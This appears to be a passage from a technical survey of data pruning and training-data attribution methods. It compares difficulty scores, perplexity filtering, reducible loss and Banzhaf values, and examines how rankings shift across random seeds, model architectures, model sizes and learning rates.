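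The original result came from a software bug. When the program tried to load the saved network from step 0, the library treated the zero as a missing value and loaded the latest saved network instead, so the supposedly untrained networks had been trained. Paul and colleagues have since corrected the paper. Kirsch confirmed the rest of the CIFAR-10 comparison, reproducing the pruning results for EL2N at epoch 20 and finding that GraNd performed about as well at that epoch.

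### Keeping hard or easy points

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) argues that whether to keep easy or hard points depends on how much data there is. It analyses a perceptron, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. A "teacher" perceptron labels random inputs, and a "student" has to recover the teacher's boundary from these examples. The difficulty score is the margin, or how far a point lies on the correct side of the boundary, so points with small margins are hard.

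Keeping the hardest examples is much better than keeping a random subset when there are many examples per parameter, but worse when there are few, in which case keeping the easiest is better. Easy points show roughly where the boundary is, and hard points fix its exact position once the student has learned the rough one. Sorscher and colleagues saw the same switch when they pruned CIFAR-10 by EL2N and trained a neural network on the result. The theory gives no threshold for neural networks, because they often generalise even with more parameters than training points.

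For the perceptron with randomly chosen data, the test error falls in proportion to one over the number of examples. With perfect margins it can fall exponentially, if the fraction of examples kept shrinks as the original dataset grows. In practice the margins come from an imperfect, briefly trained model. If that model's boundary is 10 degrees away from the true one, pruning a very large dataset to less than 24% of its original size doesn't help further. At 20 degrees the limit is 46%.

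The scores worked much less well on ImageNet than on the small datasets. Sorscher and colleagues compared eight existing scores on it, including two versions of EL2N. Most beat random pruning, but only a few matched the accuracy of the full dataset with substantially fewer images, and even those needed about 80% of them. Some classes have more easy images than others, so pruning by any of the scores worsened the imbalance between classes, and the researchers had to limit how far each class could shrink. Pretraining made pruning easier, and a network already trained on a larger image collection needed only 10% of CIFAR-10 to match fine-tuning on all of it.

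### Fine-tuning on sentence pairs

Anand, Tan and Minakova (2023), in *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling*, tested five scores on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They fine-tuned a small version of BERT, a pretrained language model. Without tuning, most of the scores did not beat random pruning.

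- EL2N helped only when computed around the second epoch, and only up to about 25% pruned. Beyond that it was worse than random.
- Self-influence computed with TracIn helped up to about 30%.
- PVI, which estimates how much usable information the input gives the model about the label, generally stopped helping after 5–10%.
- Forgetting counts consistently beat random pruning. With the 45% least forgotten pairs removed, accuracy was 84.58%, against 85.52% with all the data. However, the model learned so quickly that most pairs were never forgotten, and getting a usable ranking required a check of the entire training set every 50 steps.
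- VoG, the variance of the gradients of the model's outputs with respect to its inputs, did best. It reached 85.04% with 45% removed, after one training run and no tuning.

VoG, the best score in this comparison, doesn't use the loss. For most scores, removing easy pairs did less damage than removing hard ones, which fits Sorscher and colleagues' prediction for a large, fairly clean dataset.

### Perplexity and pretraining text

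In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) scored 7.6 billion tokens of web text with a reference model, kept the lowest, middle or highest part of the ranking, and trained new models of 124 million parameters on the text they kept. Keeping the middle gave the best results, and keeping the easiest text gave the worst. Compared with no pruning, keeping the middle 50% lowered perplexity on held-out web text by 0.97%, and keeping the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. These gains are small, about 0.01 in the loss per token.

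Marion and colleagues conclude that perplexity beats more elaborate scores, because pruning by EL2N or a measure of memorisation did about as well as random pruning. But they computed the best perplexity scores with a fully trained model of 52 billion parameters, and the EL2N scores with a partly trained model of 124 million. When they computed perplexity with the small model, the best result was about 2% worse. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the quality of the model used to compute it.

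A small reference model can still be useful. In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) scored text with a 125-million-parameter model, then trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the selected half. They used the Pile, which draws on 22 kinds of source, and Dolma, which is mostly web pages. The table gives average accuracy on 33 tasks, scaled so that 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect.

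| Data | Text kept | Model size | No pruning | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | Highest perplexity | 1 billion | 13.73 | 15.62 |
| Pile | Highest perplexity | 3 billion | 18.63 | 20.67 |
| Dolma | Middle perplexity | 1 billion | 13.84 | 15.35 |
| Dolma | Middle perplexity | 3 billion | 19.20 | 19.79 |

The collections held more text than the models could use in training, so the unpruned models also trained on only a random part of it, which makes the comparison a fair test against random selection. However, Ankner and colleagues had to find the best perplexity range for each collection by trial, and the best range for one could reduce performance on the other.

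Part of the gain may come from a change in the mix of sources. On the Pile, pruning nearly doubled the share of two web collections and cut the share of code and scientific papers to a third or less. The 3-billion-parameter model improved on common sense and language tasks, but its score on symbolic problems fell from 4.88 to 2.91.

Whether pruning counts as a success also depends on the measure. For the 1-billion-parameter model on the Pile, pruning improved the task average but raised perplexity on held-out text from 7.83 to 8.51. It would have counted as a failure by held-out perplexity, the measure Marion and colleagues mainly used.

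More recent work raises doubts about whether perplexity is worth computing. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) selects documents without a model, using the mean and spread of their tokens' frequencies in the whole corpus. This filter had the best average on 20 benchmarks and took less than a thousandth of the time of perplexity filtering. Much of the information useful for removing noisy text may therefore already be in the token counts. Perplexity remains in use for post-training. *SynthCoder* (2025), which presents a code-completion model, dropped the 5% of examples with the lowest perplexity as already mastered and the 5% with the highest as more likely to contain errors.

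Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, question whether pretraining text needs filtering. They compared 670 million tokens of raw web text with five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. Filtering helped a model with 15 million parameters. For models with 330 million or more, the raw text gave a lower loss than all five versions if training went on long enough. Models of that size also benefited from added documents with their words in random order.

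This experiment filtered text with rules and a text classifier, so it does not directly test perplexity pruning, but perplexity pruning has a similar limit. Ankner and colleagues found that pruning stopped helping when text was so scarce that training had to go through the unpruned collection more than twice. Pruning is useful when there is more text than the computing budget can cover, but with a large enough budget, the discarded text becomes worth training on.

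### Reducible loss

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, try to recover what the raw loss leaves out. Their score, RHO-LOSS, subtracts the loss of a reference model trained on held-out data:

$$\text{RHO-LOSS}(z)=L(z;\text{current model})-L(z;\text{reference model}).$$

The score is high when the current model gets a point wrong and the reference model gets it right. A point the current model has already learned has a low first term, so its score is low. A wrongly labelled point may have a high first term, but the reference model can't predict the wrong label either, so its loss is also high and the two terms mostly cancel.

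The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Let $D_t$ be the data the current model has seen and $D_{\text{ho}}$ the held-out set. The ideal score for a candidate $z$ is the improvement in held-out predictions after training on it, and with all probabilities referring to labels given their inputs,

$$\log p(D_{\text{ho}}\mid D_t,z)-\log p(D_{\text{ho}}\mid D_t)=\log p(z\mid D_t,D_{\text{ho}})-\log p(z\mid D_t).$$

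The left side measures how much the candidate helps predict the held-out data. The right side measures how much the held-out data help predict the candidate, which one can calculate without training on the candidate. It equals the loss on $z$ for a model trained on $D_t$ minus the loss on $z$ for a model trained on both sets. To save computation, Mindermann and colleagues replace the second model with one trained only on the held-out data.

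Unlike the gradient bound, this quantity can be positive or negative. In the four-point example, a reference line fitted to the validation point (2, 2) has slope 1. Its loss is zero on A, B and C and 16 on D, so the scores are 0.284, 1.138, 2.560 and −12.516. They match the leave-one-out values in sign and order, but this is an easy case because the reference line is exactly right.

Mindermann and colleagues use the score during training instead of pruning once beforehand. At each step they draw a large random batch, score every point in it, and train on the highest-scoring tenth. The next table compares the final test accuracy of this method, in percent, with that of selecting the points with the highest loss or gradient norm. Clothing-1M is a set of a million web images with many wrong labels, and SST-2 and CoLA are language tasks.

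| Data | Random order | Highest loss | Highest gradient norm | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing-1M | 70 | 65 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 90 | 61 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54 | 42 | 42 | 61 |
| CINIC-10 | 80 | 36 | 50 | 83 |
| SST-2 | 90 | 87 | 91 | 92 |
| CoLA | 76 | 78 | 79 | 80 |

Selecting by raw loss was worse than random order on four of the six datasets, while RHO-LOSS was best on all of them. On Clothing-1M, RHO-LOSS reached 69% accuracy in 2 epochs, compared with 30 epochs for random order. Computation fell by a smaller factor, 2.7, because the model has to evaluate ten points for every one it trains on.

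The reference model can be much weaker than the model in training. On Clothing-1M, it was trained on a tenth of the data and reached only 62% accuracy. But the approximations change which points get selected. On handwritten digits, the ranking from a small reference model had a Spearman correlation of only 0.51 with the ranking from the closest feasible version of the exact formula. Subtracting the reference loss also lowers the priority of correct but rare points, since the held-out set contains few examples like them.

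## How scores change between training runs of the same model

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed produce different models, so any score computed from the model changes too. Some scores change only a little, but leave-one-out values for neural networks can change so much that two rankings of the same data are uncorrelated.

### Small effects and noisy runs

A leave-one-out value is a small difference between two noisy numbers. Suppose that changing the seed moves a classifier's validation accuracy by a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.5 percentage points, and that the true effects of removing single points have a standard deviation $s$ of 0.05. If someone measures all the values twice with new seeds, averaging $r$ runs for each retrained model, the correlation between the two sets is about

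$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2/r}.$$

With one training run per removed point, the correlation between two independent sets of leave-one-out scores is 0.01. Raising it to 0.8 requires averaging over 400 runs per point, or 800,000 runs for a dataset of 2,000 points. Differences between runs affect a difficulty score much less because it uses the loss on the point itself, which varies far more from point to point than the effect of removing a point does.

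K and Søgaard measured the instability on two small problems in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021). They trained a small image network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 1,000 MNIST images, and did the same for the letters A and B. They changed one source of randomness at a time and compared how the training images ranked by influence on each test image. The table gives the average Spearman correlations for the digits. In the last two columns, both the starting parameters and the data order differ.

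| Score | New starting parameters | New data order | New batch size | Two single models | Two averages of 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.116 | 0.050 | 0.130 |
| Influence functions | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.010 | 0.035 | −0.004 |
| TracIn, saved copies | 0.830 | 0.954 | 0.938 | 0.746 | 0.936 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.664 | 0.774 | 0.704 | 0.604 | 0.749 |

Leave-one-out rankings were almost unrelated between runs, even though each retraining without a point reused the starting parameters of the full run. Averaging over 20 models barely helped, and on the letters it didn't help at all. Influence functions were no better, although K and Søgaard computed the exact inverse Hessian. Small changes in damping also altered those scores a lot. TracIn was much more stable, but with new starting parameters, only 56% of the images in its most influential tenth stayed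 there, even though the correlation over the whole list was high.

Stable scores aren't necessarily good. K and Søgaard also added a trigger pattern to 100 training images of one class, relabelled them as the other class, and checked whether these images had the most influence on test images with the same trigger. All the methods passed on the digits when averaged over 20 models. On the letters, gradient similarity failed even though its averaged rankings had a correlation of 0.981 with each other.

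Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether each training image had a detectable effect on each test image. They used 150 training images from three MNIST classes and, separately, 500 from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they compared ten runs on the full data with ten runs without the image, taking the last five saved copies of each model. They computed a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the image had no effect.

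When the starting parameters varied, the average p-value was 0.331 on MNIST and 0.692 on CIFAR-10. If no image had any effect, p-values from a well-calibrated test would average about 0.5, so most of the CIFAR-10 effects were indistinguishable from noise. With the starting parameters fixed and only the data order varying, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487. Initialisation was therefore the larger source of noise. The low MNIST average depended on using a very simple network, since adding one layer raised it from 0.025 to 0.370.

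A few pairs of training and test images had a consistent relationship across runs, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting influence scores only for such pairs. Finding them requires repeated training, which influence estimates are supposed to avoid. The estimates can also look more certain than the effects they approximate. On MNIST, the cosine similarity between gradients had an average p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.331 for retraining.

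### Five versions of the same ranking

Wang and Jia ran a larger test with 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them mislabelled. They allowed 50,000 training runs for each type of data value, enough to repeat each leave-one-out retraining about 25 times. They then repeated the training with five different seeds, giving five versions of every value. The average Spearman correlation between versions was about 0.001 for leave-one-out values and 0.038 for Shapley values.

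For both scores, under 10% of the top-ranked images stayed at the top in all five versions, whether the top meant the highest few percent or the whole top half. The share was also under 10% for the bottom-ranked images. Five random rankings would agree on about 6% of the top half. Someone who deleted the lowest-valued images after one run would therefore have deleted a largely different set after another. The values of mislabelled images also overlapped heavily with those of clean ones.

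Wang and Jia considered defining $U(S)$ as the average performance over all possible training runs on $S$. This removes the randomness from the definition, but estimating the average still takes many runs. They looked instead for a data value whose ranking changes as little as possible when the performance scores are noisy.

### The Banzhaf value and the safety margin

Their choice is the Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every subset of the other training points:

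$$\phi_i^{\text{Banzhaf}}=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\left[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\right].$$

The value emphasizes subsets that contain about half of the points because most subsets are about that size. To estimate the value, Wang and Jia train models on random subsets that include each point with probability 1/2. A point's estimated value is the average performance of the models trained on it minus the average performance of the others. Every model contributes to the estimate for every point, whereas each measured difference in the usual Shapley method counts toward only one point.

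The safety margin measures how much noise a ranking can withstand. Consider all pairs of points $i$ and $j$ where, for every subset size, adding $i$ to a subset gives performance at least $\tau$ higher on average than adding $j$. The margin is the size of the smallest change to the performance scores that could reverse the order of at least one such pair. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared score differences over all $2^n$ subsets.

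To compare $i$ with $j$, any semivalue (the family that includes leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values) multiplies $U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S\cup\{j\})$ by a weight $a_S$ and adds up the results over all subsets $S$ that contain neither point. An advantage of $\tau$ everywhere contributes $\tau\sum a_S$ to the total. Noise of a given size can change the total by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\sum a_S^2}$. Up to a constant factor, the margin is therefore

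$$\tau\,\frac{\sum a_S}{\sqrt{\sum a_S^2}}.$$

The margin, meaning the amount of noise a score can tolerate before the order of two points can reverse, is largest when all subsets have equal weight, because noise then has the same effect in every subset. With unequal weights, a small amount of noise in the most heavily weighted subsets can reverse the order. The sum has $2^{n-2}$ subsets, so equal weights give a margin of $\tau\,2^{n/2-1}$. Leave-one-out puts all its weight on one subset and has a margin of $\tau$. For 20 training points, the margins are $\tau$ for leave-one-out, about $13\tau$ for Shapley and $512\tau$ for Banzhaf.

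In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the Banzhaf values had an average correlation of 0.856 between versions. Part of their advantage over Shapley values comes from the estimation method. With 50,000 training runs, each Banzhaf estimate uses every model, while each Shapley estimate averages only about 25 differences. All five versions also used the same random subsets, so they shared any error from the choice of subsets, and it didn't lower the correlation. The correlation shows that training noise had little effect on the Banzhaf estimates, but they could still differ noticeably from the exact values.

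The theoretical guarantee applies to exact values, which can be computed only for tiny datasets. It covers only pairs in which one point has the advantage at every subset size, so it doesn't apply if $i$ is better in small datasets and $j$ in large ones. It also assumes the worst possible pattern of noise. If the performance on each subset has independent noise of size $\sigma$, the total noise is about $\sigma\,2^{n/2}$, which is within the Banzhaf margin only if $\tau$ is at least twice $\sigma$. Few training points have an advantage that large. Ordinary training noise is less harmful than the worst case because much of it cancels in the average, so the ranking can be stable even where the guarantee doesn't hold.

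The margin also doesn't measure whether the ranking is useful, which Wang and Jia tested separately on 13 datasets. When they trained networks with each point weighted by its value, Banzhaf values gave the best accuracy on ten datasets and tied for best on another. Banzhaf values were best at finding mislabelled points on six datasets. On a fraud dataset, the F1 score for detecting these points was 0.65 with Shapley values and 0.47 with Banzhaf values.

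### Two removals with the same average effect

The order of the training data can change influence scores, even when only examples of the same class switch places. *f-INE* describes two runs on MNIST that differed only in the order of the first two images of the digit 1. One of these images had a high influence score when it came earlier and a much lower score when it came later.

Averaging over many orders would give each image one number, but two images with the same average can differ in how much their effects vary between runs. In an example from *f-INE*, removing a harmful point $d_1$ always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing $d_2$ raises it by 1% one time in ten and otherwise changes nothing. The average gain is 0.1% in both cases. Someone who retrains once should remove $d_1$, since removing $d_2$ will probably have no effect. But if they train 20 models and keep the best, they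 should remove $d_2$, because there is an 88% chance that at least one model gains 1%.

*f-INE* replaces the average with a hypothesis test, which uses the result of one training run to decide whether the training data included the point. The probability of deciding that the point was absent when it was present is $\alpha$, and the probability of deciding that it was present when it was absent is $\beta$. The trade-off curve gives the lowest possible $\beta$ for each $\alpha$. A lower curve means that the point is more influential.

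The curves for $d_1$ and $d_2$ can cross. The table gives the chance of correctly detecting each removal if accuracy also varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

| False-alarm rate $\alpha$ | $d_1$ removed | $d_2$ removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 50% | 63% | 55% |

A strict test more often detects the point with the rare large gain, while a lenient test more often detects the point with the small steady gain. Neither point is more influential at every error rate, so the curves alone don't give a ranking.

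To get a ranking, *f-INE* uses the fact that training consists of many similar steps. By an argument like the central limit theorem, the combined trade-off curve approaches the curve for distinguishing two normal distributions with the same spread and means $\mu$ apart. A single signed number then describes the whole curve:

$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For $d_1$, $\mu$ is 0.33 at every $\alpha$, because the gain is a third of the variation between runs. For $d_2$ the normal approximation fails, and $\mu$ is about 1.0 at an $\alpha$ of 1% but only 0.13 at 50%. The algorithm takes the value of $\mu$ with the largest magnitude, so it would rank $d_2$ first. That suits someone who trains many models and keeps the best, but someone who retrains only once would still do better to remove $d_1$.

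Measuring these curves directly would take hundreds of retrainings. The algorithm instead follows one run, together with an auxiliary model that helps remove trends. After each epoch, it compares the gradient of a test example with the gradients of a random batch that includes the training point and of another batch that doesn't. It uses the two lists of similarities in place of results from runs with and without the point. This assumes that variation within one run resembles variation between runs.

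In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, the training data included instructions with a negative slant on Joe Biden. The fifth of the examples that this method ranked as most influential contained over 60% of the slanted ones, compared with 44% for LESS, which averages gradient similarities. Over three training runs, the method's scores also varied 64% less than those from LESS, relative to their means. At finding mislabelled MNIST images, the method was only 0.05% better than TracIn.

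### Predicting the distribution of outcomes

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) study the whole range of possible training runs. A dataset and a training procedure determine a probability distribution over trained models, and therefore over any measurement of them, such as the loss on a test example. They define the influence of a training point as how this distribution changes when the point is removed.

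One can measure the difference by comparing the means, which gives the average leave-one-out effect, or the variances. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it responds to changes in both position and shape. In the example with $d_1$ and $d_2$, removing $d_1$ leaves the variance of the accuracy unchanged, while removing $d_2$ doubles it from 0.09 to 0.18.

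In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. The second point had the largest influence by Wasserstein distance. On MNIST, they predicted which images to remove to make a network's output more consistent between runs, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

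Researchers can avoid retraining for every removal by training several models on the full data and estimating how each would have turned out without a given training point. Unrolled differentiation can provide this estimate by tracking how sensitive the parameters are to the point's weight through every training step. MAGIC, a 2025 method by Ilyas and Engstrom, belongs to the same family. Adding the estimated shifts to the trained models gives an approximate sample of retrained models, and the difference between this sample and the original one gives the point's influence.

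For long training runs, influence functions can replace unrolled differentiation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the sensitivities computed by unrolling converge to the influence-function formula plus a component along directions in which the loss is flat. The learning rate must shrink in a suitable way and training must settle into a local minimum, but the loss doesn't need to be bowl-shaped. On a small regression task, the correlation between the two methods reached about 90% late in training.

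They therefore interpret the poor agreement between influence functions and retraining differently, summarising their view as "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy". An estimate could correctly predict the shift in the distribution and still have almost no correlation with the result of a single retraining. That is a plausible explanation for many of the low correlations in earlier studies. However, Nguyen and colleagues compared averages over 50 saved models and still found no correlation between leave-one-out values and any of the estimates. Those averages came from only ten separate runs, which may be too few to detect such small effects, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

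### Fixing the run

The noise disappears if the score is defined for a single run, with the starting parameters and sequence of batches held fixed. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) call this score trajectory-specific leave-one-out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*. It measures how leaving a point out of one training step changes the final validation loss, and is the same quantity as Hara and colleagues' SGD-influence.

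Wang and colleagues compute it for all points by working backwards from the end of training. They give each use of a training point a vector $v$, whose dot product with the gradient of the validation loss is the estimated influence. For a point $z^*$ in the batch at step $s$,

$$v_s(z^*)=\eta_s\,g_s(z^*)-\eta_s\sum_{t>s}\sum_{z\in B_t}\left(g_t(z)^\top g_s(z^*)\right)v_t(z),$$

where $g_t(z)$ is the gradient for point $z$ at step $t$, $\eta_s$ is the learning rate and $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$. The first term is the immediate effect of the step. The second subtracts what later training would have supplied anyway, and it is largest when later points have similar gradients. For example, take a model with one parameter, a learning rate of 0.1, and two identical points with a gradient of 1 at the last two steps. The later one gets 0.1 and the earlier one gets $0.1-0.1\times1\times0.1=0.09$.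 An influence function computed from the final model would give them the same score.

The calculation needs the gradient of each training point at the step when it was used. Wang and colleagues save compressed gradients during training and process one layer at a time. For a language model with 410 million parameters, this took 171 gigabytes of storage. The backward pass was about 16 times as fast as computing the stored vectors for an efficient version of influence functions. On a small MNIST network, the estimates had a high Spearman correlation with the results of retraining under the same batch order. But the formula assumes plain gradient descent, so the errors that Deng and colleagues found with AdamW apply here too.

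In the language model, a batch's influence depended strongly on its place in the run. It was very high for a short period at the start, low through the early and middle part of training, and then rose gradually toward the end. Wang and colleagues therefore tried selecting batches only during the early and late periods, which made up less than half of the training time. This saved computation and gave nearly the same performance as selecting throughout.

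A text may therefore have a low score in one run because it came up in the middle of training, and shuffling the data could raise that score. In an experiment with GPT-2, a copy of a training text was not the most influential example for that text after the first epoch, because the copy had appeared during the low-influence period. It was the most influential after the second and third epochs.

### Choosing a remedy

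These methods handle the randomness in different ways, and they measure different things.

| Method | Question | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, averaged over runs | How much does average performance change without this point? | Many runs per point |
| Banzhaf value (Wang and Jia) | How much does the point add to a random subset, usually about half the data? | Many runs, shared by all points; 50,000 for 2,000 images |
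| Hypothesis test (*f-INE*) | How easily can one tell whether training included the point? | One run and an auxiliary model, with gradients throughout |
| Distributional influence (Mlodozeniec and colleagues) | How does the range of outcomes change without the point? | Several runs, with a sensitivity estimate for each |
| Trajectory-specific leave-one-out (Wang and colleagues) | How would this model differ if one step had skipped the point? | One run, with stored gradients and a backward pass |

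Someone who wants to explain the behaviour of an existing model should score the data for the run that produced it, since other runs would have produced other models. Someone who pays for data, or prunes a dataset to train a new model, needs an effect that holds on average over runs. The Banzhaf value is practical for a few thousand points and a small network, but it can give a high score to a point that helps when the model is trained on half the data and adds nothing when it is trained on all of it.

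Recomputing the scores with a new seed before pruning shows whether the same points fall below the threshold. If the two rankings are unrelated, as the leave-one-out rankings on CIFAR-10 were, pruning by either one differs little from pruning at random. For scores that need only gradients or losses, this check roughly doubles the computation, which is still far less than a single round of leave-one-out retraining.

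## How scores change with the model's type, size and training settings

Averaging scores over seeds reduces the noise between runs of one model, but not the differences between models. If a team scores its data with a small network and then trains a large one, or only changes the learning rate, a training point's score can differ between the two models even if both scores are exact.

### Three models of the same four points

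Fitting the points A (1, 1), B (2, 2), C (3, 3) and D (4, 0) involves no randomness, so any change in their leave-one-out values must come from the model. Two alternatives to a line through the origin are a line with an intercept, $y=a+bx$, and a constant, $y=c$, which is the simplest. Least squares sets $c$ to the average training label, 1.5, and the loss at the validation point (2, 2) is 0.25. Without A, the average rises to 1.667 and the loss falls to 0.111, so A has a leave-one-out value of −0.139.

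| Point | Line through the origin | Constant | Line with an intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.080 | −0.139 | +0.284 |
| B | +0.377 | +0.194 | +0.167 |
| C | +1.184 | +0.750 | +0.575 |
| D | −1.138 | −0.250 | −0.160 |

A is a correct record, but it is harmful under the constant model, which ignores $x$, so A's low label only pulls the prediction further below 2. The first two models rank the points in the same order (Spearman correlation of 1), but deleting every point with a negative value would remove A under one model and keep it under the other. Adding an intercept also changes the order. A then ranks above B because it keeps the left end of the line low, and without it the prediction at $x=2$ overshoots to 2.667.

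### Difficulty scores across architectures

Difficulty scores also depend on the model. The constant model has a loss of 2.25 on both C and D, whereas the line through the origin has a clearly higher loss on D than on C.

In neural networks, the overall ranking of examples by difficulty seems fairly robust. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) measures how many layers a network needs before its prediction settles, and reports high consistency across seeds and similar architectures. According to the paper, agreement should be imperfect because architectures differ in what they learn easily. Two convolutional networks, for example, should have more in common with each other than with a fully connected one.

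Kwok and colleagues studied the scores of individual images rather than whole rankings. They trained 20 networks of each of several types, using ResNets and VGGs of different widths and depths, and tested whether each image's score changed between types by more than seed noise could explain. Only a minority of images had scores that didn't depend on the model. The scores of eight model-sensitive images were enough to tell a VGG from a ResNet. This matters when deleting individual images based on another model's scores, even if the two models' rankings agree well overall.

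### Small and large models

Teams that train large language models mostly want to know whether a small proxy model can stand in for a large one. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models with about 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten training sets. Six of the sets each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia or books. Selection algorithms produced the other four, including one chosen to be as unhelpful as possible. They measured every model's loss on six test sets.

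The losses of a 57-million-parameter proxy closely tracked those of the largest model across the ten training sets, although the proxy took 175 times less computation to train. This could hold even on tests where the small models' accuracy was no better than guessing. The smallest proxy, which used 370 times less computation, matched the largest model less closely on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA. On SQuAD, even the 57-million-parameter proxy predicted the loss on individual questions less reliably.

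Those results compare whole training sets, and very different ones. To test scores for single points, Khaddaj and colleagues used datamodels, which predict the loss on a test example $z$ by adding up one weight for each training point in the subset $S$:

$$\hat f_z(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\tau_i(z).$$

They estimated the weights with TRAK, the random-projection method, on image networks of different widths, using the smaller networks as proxies for the largest. They then trained the largest network on random subsets and calculated the Spearman correlation between its predicted and actual losses. On ImageNet, the correlation was 0.21 with weights from the largest network itself and 0.19 with weights from the worst proxy, though some proxies were 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it fell sharply only for proxies more than 1,000 times smaller. Using a small proxy therefore added little error, but even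 the largest network's own weights predicted its losses weakly. All the networks were versions of ResNet-18, with training settings designed to transfer between widths, so the result doesn't apply to changes of architecture.

Khaddaj and colleagues found a narrower useful range of proxy sizes when they selected data. They used proxies of 125 million to 760 million parameters to choose pretraining text for the largest model. Every proxy's selection did much better than a random one. But the advantage began to shrink when the proxy used about a quarter of the large model's training computation, whereas losses on whole training sets still agreed at a 175-fold gap.

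### Different architectures and model families

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the architecture in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*. Their target model was ResNet-9, a small image network, trained on 5,000 photographs of cats and dogs. They computed TRAK scores with various proxy models and tested the scores as Khaddaj and colleagues did, retraining ResNet-9 on 50 random subsets.

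| Proxy | Parameters relative to target | Correlation with target's results |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Deeper ResNet-9 | 2.28 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.10 |
| TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.14 |
| Fully connected network | 0.041 | 0.05 |

Architecture mattered more than size. The deeper ResNet-9 has almost the same number of parameters as ResNet-18 but was nearly three times as good a proxy. TinyResNet also did better than ResNet-18, with less than a hundredth of its parameters. Some of the low correlations may occur because TRAK works badly on certain networks, and the test compared every proxy only with ResNet-9.

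Zhang and colleagues also trained the proxies to imitate the target's outputs. The outputs became more similar, but the scores hardly improved. TRAK depends on gradients, which can differ even when two models make the same predictions.

Influence scores can agree poorly between language models from different developers, even though the models share most of their architecture. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families on examples of bad advice and scored each example by its influence on harmful answers elsewhere. Spearman correlations between the scores were 0.75 to 0.85 for different seeds of the same model. Between models, they were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for career and educational advice.

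When Paulo and colleagues filtered the data for OLMo and retrained it, filtering by OLMo's own scores generally changed its behaviour more than filtering by other models' scores. Proxies from the same family had no clear advantage, possibly because the models' pretraining data matters more than their architecture. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest the same explanation for why influential examples affect fine-tuning differently across models.

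### A small change in learning rate

Rankings can change even if the architecture and size stay the same. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained GPT2-Small (125 million parameters) on two versions of the DCLM web collection, the original and one with stricter rules for removing repeated text. The original gave a lower validation loss and better results on five benchmarks at one learning rate, but the stricter version gave better results on both measures at a slightly higher rate. Both learning rates were typical choices, and the experiment used three seeds.

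This experiment ranks whole data sets, not single training points, but the explanation starts from the same gradients as influence scores. If the model takes one step with learning rate $\eta$ on data with average loss $\ell$, the validation loss changes by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}^\top\nabla\ell+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla\ell^\top H_{\text{val}}\nabla\ell,$$

where $H_{\text{val}}$ is the Hessian of the validation loss. The first term rewards data whose gradient matches the validation gradient. The second accounts for curvature and grows with the square of the learning rate, so it can reverse the order of two data sets when the steps get larger.

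The reversal can be reproduced with three data sets, each containing copies of just A, B or C, and a line through the origin that starts at a slope of 0. One step at a learning rate of 0.01 gives slopes of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.18. C gets closest to the correct slope of 1, so it has the lowest validation loss. One step at a learning rate of 0.1 gives slopes of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.8. B now has the lowest loss, 0.16, and C overshoots so far that it ties with A at 2.56.

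Wang and colleagues tested the problem on 23 data recipes:

- ten mixtures of sources from the Pile
- three established web collections
- six mixtures of text with high and low perplexity
- four versions of DCLM with different rules for repeated text

They ranked the recipes with small proxy models and again with much larger ones. For the larger models, they tuned the learning rate, batch size and weight decay separately for each recipe, as a team would before an expensive training run.

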